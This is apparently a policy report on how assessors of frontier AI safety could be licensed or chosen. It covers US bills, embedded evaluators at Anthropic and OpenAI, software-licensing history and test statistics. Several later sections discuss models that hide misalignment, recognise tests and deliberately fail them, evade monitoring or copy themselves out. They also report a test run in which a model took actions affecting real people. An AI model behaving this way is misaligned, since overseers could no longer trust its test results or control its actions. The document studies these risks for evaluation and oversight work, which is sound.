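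The FRONTIER Act is the most developed attempt in Congress to write the approval of assessors into law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of outside check with different requirements.

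The first is an annual audit of whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. It applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had revenue above $50 million. The developer hires the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This condition applies to the firm and is rather loose, because a firm that employed such people in the past could assign others to the audit.

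The second check applies only to the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and precautions are adequate. Checking adequacy as well as compliance matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

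An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering:

- the tests and methods it will use
- how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in frontier AI
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of its own assessors and those of its subcontractors

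The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, so the organisation's licence would depend on the qualifications of individuals. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. This resembles railway accreditation, except that a government official decides. The official would judge the people named or described in the plan, but a licensed organisation could later hire others, which is the same gap that Congress closed in aviation. The regulations could close it by requiring approval of each new lead assessor, which would be far easier than approving 1,500 people at Boeing.

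The grounds for revocation are stricter than any on the railway. An organisation would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if it failed in its duties under the law. It would also lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete, which would help keep assessments up to date, provided the Under Secretary's staff can recognise an obsolete method.

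The remaining ground for losing a licence is that a model the organisation verified turns out not to have its catastrophic risks acceptably under control. The organisation keeps its licence only if it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This gives it a strong reason to examine models thoroughly, but also a reason to recommend a correction for every conceivable weakness, which could obscure the important ones. The bill defines acceptable control as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor of railway signalling can compare a failure rate with a target, but a verification organisation would also have to value a model's benefits, and few of the engineers and biologists it hires will have any training in that.

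Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations and leaving them free to improve their methods. Competition may improve those methods, but it may also reward the organisation that developers find easiest to satisfy, as happened with the electrical inspectors who compete for landlords' business. The threat of revocation would have to outweigh that incentive. Anthropic has drafted its own bill but promised to revise it after safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

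### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy an Illinois auditor as well as a federal assessor.

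| Bill | Who assesses the developer | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a model the approval it needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards that models must meet, and block release |

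In September, Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. In December, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The bill would license the models themselves, so the verifier's findings would matter more. A railway proposer can overrule its assessment body in writing, but a developer that needs a licence for its model could not ignore a verifier whose report the regulator trusted.

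The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline in November and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the Act, government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, including for internal use. This would cover the dangers that arise before release, which one evaluator raised with Groves and colleagues.

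When the government employs evaluators directly, there is no firm to approve. The government sets the expertise it wants, recruits the evaluators and can remove those who perform badly, so it makes a hiring decision instead of a licensing one. The evaluators' income also wouldn't depend on the developer, which would avoid the flaw that remained at Boeing after 2020.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. To license verification organisations, a government has to write regulations, review plans and supervise private bodies before anyone tests a model, which is a lot of work for so few developers.

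The weakness of embedding government evaluators is staffing. CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards that would have a central role under the SAFE AI Act, had a budget of $15 million when the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026) appeared. The earlier proposal described in the FAQ would have raised that to $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Without something similar, embedded evaluators could end up like the FAA's small office at Boeing, with formal authority over people who understand the product much better than they do. Even if developers couldn't dismiss these evaluators, their own superiors could still ignore them, as FAA managers did when they overruled their specialists.

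Assessment is difficult under either route. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A licence could at least require an organisation to explain its methods to experts who might see the problem. A government team would need an equivalent requirement, because nobody would be licensing it.

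Developers will have to choose assessors before any of these bills can help them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days after enactment just to write the licensing rules, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

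## Leaving assessors unlicensed for now

Six AI developers have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and none of those auditors will need a licence. Introducing a licence too early could do harm. The closest precedent is the American attempt to license software engineers, which began in Texas in 1998. The examination was discontinued in 2019.

### Why a licence might do harm

Until recently, outside testers often received the final version of a model shortly before its release. An examination written in 2024 would probably have tested how well people could evaluate a model at that stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such testing also misses dangers that depend on a company's monitoring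 and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and was preparing to work inside AI companies when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the example is a good one. Once people have paid for a course and passed an examination, they have a reason to defend the methods they learned.

A licence could also exclude capable people, who are scarce. Some of the six reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had never worked on a safety case. A rule requiring that experience would have kept them out of a review that found undefined terms and missing steps. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside teams use their own methods, which a licence tied to approved methods might not allow.

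Licensing would give existing assessors an advantage, since they would probably write the examination. Large firms could also spread the cost of courses and renewals over many contracts, while a university group with one good idea for a test might not bother to apply.

The last worry is that a license would give assessors' conclusions more authority than they deserve. If METR reports that a risk is low and explains why, readers can examine the explanation, but they may accept the same conclusion from a licensed assessor without checking the reasoning. Nobody knows how far many test results carry over to deployment, and passing a licensing exam wouldn't enable an assessor to tell.

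People who want to delay licensing would rely on other safeguards: good access to the developer's systems, published findings, rival assessments and the assessor's track record.

### Texas and the ACM

American states license engineers individually. Applicants usually need a degree and several years of experience, and must pass two examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on a particular discipline. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline, making Texas the first state to license software engineers. No examination in software existed, so the board at first relied on applicants' experience and references.

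The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, had been working with the IEEE Computer Society to develop software engineering as a profession, and they planned a guide to its body of knowledge. In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature, and in 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint work. It argued that no body of knowledge was mature enough to assure the public that someone who had mastered it could produce reliable software.

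The ACM also had objections that would remain even if software engineering had a mature body of knowledge. It thought the engineering licence, designed around civil engineering, did not fit the way people build software. It also expected licences to give false assurance and exclude many of the best software engineers.

Opponents of licensing AI assessors need to say which of these arguments they are making. Those who think the knowledge is immature should be able to say what would make it mature enough, whereas waiting won't help if the problem is false assurance.

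### Knight and Leveson against Parnas

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in safety-critical software, worked on an ACM task force that considered licensing the people who write it. They argued against licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (*Communications of the ACM*, November 2002). The general engineering examination covered subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers had studied or would use, and the profession had not agreed on what a software examination should contain. They argued that a licence based on such examinations would keep out good people without giving the public much protection.

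Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They found programming errors, but they also found that the manufacturer had removed hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier machines and had responded poorly to reports from hospitals. Licensing programmers might have led to better code, but it would have done little about managers who trusted the software too much.

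In the same issue, the Canadian computer scientist David Parnas argued for licensing in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*. Canadian provinces restrict the practice of engineering to people with a licence, and software had taken over functions that licensed engineers used to design in hardware. Parnas considered software engineering a branch of engineering and thought the public deserved the same protection, although a licence sets only a minimum standard and does not guarantee a perfect product. He held that the field had a core of knowledge worth examining candidates on, including mathematics, design principles and careful documentation, which lasts much longer than any programming language.

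The two sides could agree that the knowledge was incomplete, but they disagreed about whether the part an examiner could test was the part that prevents accidents. Parnas's argument works if some people cause harm because they have not learned what the profession already knows, whereas Knight and Leveson's works if learning the testable part protects the public too little to justify the cost and the false confidence. Neither side had a study comparing software written by licensed and unlicensed engineers.

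Parnas's argument is persuasive for the more settled parts of assessing frontier AI. An assessor who can't spot a missing premise should not be reviewing a safety case, however young the field is. The argument is weaker for judging how far test results carry over to deployment.

Parnas's own career gives some support to doing without licences. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He published essays explaining why nobody could trust such software, partly because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. His reputation got the essays read, but their force came from reasons that other experts could check. Experts could check them without secret documents because they concerned software in general. Many assessors of frontier AI, however, base their conclusions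 on confidential material that their readers can't see.

### The examination that 81 people took

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes licensing examinations for American states, first offered one in software engineering in April 2013, almost 15 years after the Texas decision. In March 2018 NCEES announced that it would stop offering it after the April 2019 sitting. By the announcement, 81 people had taken the examination in five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers.

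That is about 16 candidates at a time, which makes an examination hard to run well. Suppose half of all suitable candidates would pass. With a group of 16, the pass rate would typically vary by about 12 percentage points through luck alone:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 16) = 0.125

If an examination's pass rate fell from 50% to 35%, the examiners could not tell whether the paper was harder or the candidates were weaker. An examination for frontier AI assessors would have the same problem, because the field is small and its methods keep changing.

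Opponents of licensing can fairly conclude that creating an examination does not create demand for it, and few employers seem to have missed this one since it ended. But its end does not prove that the ACM was right about the body of knowledge. The IEEE Computer Society had published a guide to that body of knowledge in 2004, and NCEES was able to write an examination, though few candidates took it.

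Supporters can reply that most of those developers had no need for the licence. American states commonly exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and many programmers had never taken an engineering degree. Signal engineers in Britain, by contrast, want IRSE's licence because Network Rail requires it. Low demand for a mostly optional licence is weak evidence of how useful a compulsory one would be. However, in more than 20 years supporters did not persuade American lawmakers to make licensing compulsory for most software work.

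The end of the examination leaves open whether licensed engineers wrote safer software, since 81 candidates were far too few to show it.

The software engineering precedent is weakest on demand. Software engineers work for thousands of employers, and no single employer could have made the licence necessary. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and if they refused access to unlicensed assessors, every assessor would have to apply for a licence. A licence for this field could therefore become compulsory very quickly, which could entrench a bad syllabus just as quickly.

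### The White House deadline

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

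The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies then agreed with the administration's AI task force:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for technical controls |
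| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The published commitments set no qualification for the auditor beyond being external and independent, so a company could hire a safety laboratory, an accounting firm or a consultancy. They also set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Even the assessor's job is unclear. In September it was to assess whether controls worked. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement under which the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Someone could be good at checking whether staff follow a procedure but not know how to tell whether a model is hiding something.

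The dates are also in an awkward order, because the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. A company will probably choose an auditor before it knows exactly what skills the audit needs. A good auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but anyone who helps write them should not later judge whether they are adequate.

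The short deadline supports both sides of the argument over licensing. There is hardly time to design a sensible licence before then, so requiring one would probably delay the audits or produce a token examination. But a rushed appointment with no stated qualifications could leave a company with a weak auditor, and a less informed client would have trouble noticing.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors

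Anthropic and OpenAI have already arranged for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer. Anthropic has given one team employee-like access to its systems and staff, while OpenAI's assessors have less access. Both companies chose organisations they knew, and neither asked for a professional credential.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators. Expertise includes knowing how evaluations can go wrong, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. Independence means evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, which had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The company is also working with SecureBio,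 a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture fits Anthropic's description of independence less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has reasons beyond the contract to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Its evaluators may still be competent and honest, but testing their technical skill would not address the conflict of interest, and a licence would address it only if it came with rules about funding.

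A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research had already tested OpenAI's training against scheming, and METR had tried to get past its monitoring. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for examining their behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four credible partners but also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

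Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening resembles a licence issued by the company under assessment, but it doesn't cover competence, which Transluce judges for itself.

The jobs differ a good deal:

| Assessor and company | What it will examine | Notable condition |
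|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six staff have company laptops and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work against their developers and escape notice | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run |
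| Goodfire at OpenAI | A model's internal workings during training | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's work is closest to reviewing someone else's safety argument. Goodfire's work is useful, but it involves helping to improve the system, which an independent safety assessor in Britain would avoid.

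Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI says these agreements honour its commitments under the White House accord. If the task force agrees, an "external auditor" could be a research group on a six-week pilot at one company and a paid consultancy at another.

### Access and publication in practice

The case for waiting to license assessors depends heavily on how much access they have. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo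 Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

Such conversations can reveal things an assessor has not thought to ask about. On the Cambrian railway, for instance, the assessor needed someone to mention that the French design had changed after SNCF reviewed it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

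Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is sensible for a pilot because readers can see what the assessor was not allowed to examine. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a standard can make reports easier to compare without restricting who may write them.

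Both companies limit publication. Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it can still require METR to remove information in predefined categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides what falls within them. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

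Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's AI research, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

Under OpenAI's stricter terms, the company may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement.

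Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives those results unredacted and can act on them, while the public learns only about released models. Readers would most like reassurance about unreleased models, since some of the worst dangers may arise before release, but publication is least able to replace a credential there.

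### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the government license verification organisations.

Anthropic's public statements about embedded evaluation suggest a reason not to license assessors yet. When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A government that licensed evaluators now would have to decide all of this before anyone had much experience of the work. Anthropic aims to make proposals by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes lists funding, access and independence among the subjects, but not how to establish an evaluator's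 competence.

The critics' main complaint was about the government's limited power, not assessors' credentials. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, because the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. They also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

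Leaving evaluators unlicensed could make the court test harder to meet. Much of the government's evidence about an unreleased model would probably come from evaluators, and if no public body had checked their competence, a developer's lawyers could attack their methods and qualifications. A licence isn't essential, because judges already decide whether expert witnesses are qualified, but here they would have to decide quickly and in a field with few agreed standards. A developer could also choose a lenient evaluator, and the government couldn't respond by revoking the evaluator's licence.

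### Rival assessments and track records

A second opinion can expose a lenient or careless assessor, but only if both assessors examine the same claim. OpenAI has mostly given its four assessors different questions. The closest the programme comes to a rival assessment is that Apollo Research and Transluce will both examine whether OpenAI's tests would reveal deception. If they disagree, readers will get information that a certificate could not provide.

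Agreement between assessors would be less informative than it seems. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Assessors of frontier AI read the same papers and use similar tests, so they may share blind spots too. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which limits how many separate opinions the two companies' programmes can supply.

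An assessor's track record is hard to interpret when catastrophes are rare. Suppose an assessor puts the risk of catastrophe from each of 15 models at 1%, while a critic puts it at 5%. The chance that no model causes a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, if the assessor is right, and 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, if the critic is. A record with no catastrophes would therefore favour the assessor's estimate by less than two to one, even though the critic's estimate is five times as high.

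A better record would consist of smaller claims that people can check sooner, such as whether a test missed an ability that users later found. METR has been building such a record for longer than most. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and METR takes no payment for them. In 2025 it assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. A newcomer could earn a reputation in the same way without anyone's permission, at least for testing publicly available models. Showing skill at judging a company's internal evidence would be harder, because a newcomer needs a reputation to get access to it.

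## What an assessor of frontier AI safety claims would need to know

Opponents of licensing assessors often say that the field has too little settled knowledge to examine anyone on, as the ACM once said of software engineering. One way to check this is to identify what the assessors needed to know in a real assessment. METR's October 2026 review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, is a good choice because it judged a whole safety argument rather than a single test.

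### What METR's October review involved

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by secretly altering the results of safety research. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The claim mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

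Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, hidden kinds that affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and hidden kinds that appear only in certain situations. For each, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

Most of the factors are verbal estimates. The argument depends heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If they had such abilities, Anthropic's failure to find hidden misalignment would be weak evidence that none exists.

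METR has sometimes had more evidence than the internal report that Jurkovic and colleagues used. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic also supplied a critique by its own staff, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

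These steps took different skills. The reviewers had to analyze the argument to accept its conclusion without accepting its reasons. Relying on the models' limits required knowing which abilities a catastrophe would take and how well tests measure them. Comparing the withheld examples with the public account required knowing how monitoring fails. The doubt about methods was essentially statistical, because a search that would find nothing whether the risk was low or high gives no evidence that the risk is low.

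### A proposed body of knowledge

The ISA Working Group's three headings of technical skill, behaviour and knowledge also suit frontier AI, but knowledge needs different treatment. The group leaves buyers to specify the required knowledge each time, because train assessors and reactor assessors need to know different things. Frontier AI assessors work on broadly similar systems from a few companies, so one document could list what they should all know, as long as somebody revised it often.

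The table grades the state of knowledge on each subject. Knowledge is settled if competent specialists would agree on which answers to mark right. It is usable but disputed if an assessor can learn something from current methods but specialists disagree about how much. It is missing if nobody has a reliable way to answer the question. No professional body has agreed these grades, and a specialist could reasonably grade several subjects one step higher or lower.

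| Subject | Kind of competence | What a candidate should be able to do | State of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of safety arguments | Technical | Find missing premises and pieces of evidence that would fail together | Settled |
| Threat models | Knowledge | Trace how harm could happen and name routes the developer left out | Usable but disputed |
| Design and statistics of capability tests | Technical | Set a threshold in advance and work out what a result rules out | Settled |
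| Ways tests understate ability | Technical | Tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test | Usable but disputed |
| Models that recognise tests | Technical | Estimate how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test | Missing |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Technical | Attack a safeguard and estimate how much bad behaviour it misses | Usable but disputed |
| Interpretability | Knowledge | Judge whether evidence from inside a model rules out hidden aims | Missing |
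| Information security | Knowledge | Check what a model under test can reach, and who can copy it | Settled, except against very capable models |
| The developer's organisation | Knowledge | Compare what staff do with what the procedures require | Usable but disputed |

The behavioural criteria need the least change. An assessor has to resist pressure whether assessing a model or a train, and should "know their own limitations", as the ISA Working Group puts it. In frontier AI, that includes admitting when the evidence can be read in several ways. METR did so when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reporting that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine the evidence.

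### Taking an argument apart

Anthropic's report contains good exam questions for assessors. In one part, Anthropic argues that safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model inside the company before it did catastrophic harm. The model would likely have to misbehave several times, and many of those attempts would likely happen where Anthropic monitors. Anthropic would likely notice at least one and would then likely prevent the harm.

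A candidate should ask what "likely" means. If each step has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four do is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If each step has a 95% probability, the combined probability is about 81%. Either per-step figure could count as "likely", but only the higher one supports Anthropic's conclusion that it would likely prevent the harm by this route.

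An assessor could also be asked which pieces of evidence would fail together. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment of the kind that affects their behaviour nearly everywhere. It relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to support a stronger conclusion is fair if they could fail independently. But the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests both assume that a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment, so both fail if that assumption is wrong.

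Assessors also need to keep track of which version of an argument they are judging. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated three weeks apart, and published what had changed between the reviews. Logic and basic probability do not change with each new model, so examiners could mark questions like these with little disagreement.

Examiners would find it harder to mark answers about threat models, which are accounts of how harm could come about. Anthropic's covers eight routes, including a model holding back effort on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a major government. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concentrates on rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission.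 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot it describes.

A candidate should be able to match each route to the tests and safeguards that are supposed to cover it, and then look for missing routes. In May, METR found one missing from Anthropic's argument about automated research. The argument covered what would happen once AI could do all the work, but AI could dangerously speed up research well before then.

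Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, but that mostly means that careful people have thought of no other threats. Railway engineers can't prove completeness either, though they have had many more accidents to learn from. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) warns against pursuing specific, measurable questions at the expense of broader exploration, which can uncover harms that nobody had foreseen.

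### What a test with no failures proves

Bogen also recommends that evaluators decide before running a test which results would cause concern. Otherwise, a developer can look at the score and then decide it is acceptable. Once the threshold is set, a candidate should be able to work out what a result means.

Suppose assessors give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected server, and it never succeeds. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

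(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The assessors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

This is weaker than it may sound, because at a true rate of 3%, about 30 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a success. For the railway target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years with a single system. Railway engineers can't rely on testing alone to show that a system meets that target, so they also check how it was designed and built.

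Even the 3% upper bound depends on assumptions that a candidate should be able to state and check. One is that the trials are independent. If the 100 attempts are ten tries at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the assessors have only ten separate results and the bound rises to 26%.

The trials must also represent real use. Suppose 10% of real attempts involve something the assessors left out, such as a better tool or help from an expert. The tests give no information about those attempts, so all of them could succeed. The upper bound for real use as a whole is then

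0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.13

And the model must behave in the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and deliberately fails every one it recognises. If q is its success rate when it suspects nothing, the assessors will see successes at a rate of only (1 − r) × q, so all they have shown is that

q < 0.03 ÷ (1 − r)

| Share of tests the model recognises | What 100 clean trials show about its real success rate |
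|---|---|
| None | Below 3% |
| Half | Below 6% |
| 90% | Below 30% |
| 97% or more | Nothing |

Running more trials lowers the 0.03 but doesn't reveal r, so a low estimate of a model's ability can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

A test that elicits unwanted behaviour is harder to explain away than one that doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This proves that the model can and sometimes will behave this way. The 95% interval for the rate, calculated with a standard formula, is about 11% to 35%.

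But that interval applies only to repeats of this test. Anthropic had disabled the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on its public models, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. A candidate who explained why a clean result proves too little, but then quoted 21% as the chance of misbehaviour in normal use, would also be reading too much into a test result, this time in a way that could overstate the risk.

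### When a low score misleads

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools, stopped it too early or wrote confusing instructions. A candidate should be able to read the failed attempts, fix what went wrong, run the test again and report how much the score changed.

Comparing different kinds of evidence also helps assessors. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It uses them alongside public information about how AI performs in real work, and notes what one would expect to see from more capable models but nobody has seen. If a model did badly on a benchmark but was already doing similar work for paying customers, an assessor should suspect the benchmark.

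Very high scores can also mislead, because when a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show how much more the model could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point, and that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" with noticeably less conviction. If testers use harder tasks, they have to estimate how hard those tasks are, often by paying people to attempt them. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to such estimates. Agents can now complete programming tasks that may take a person weeks, so these comparisons are slow and expensive.

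Specialists broadly agree on these causes of misleading scores, and fixing them often helps. They can still disagree about when to stop, because nobody can prove that one more improvement would not have revealed a dangerous ability.

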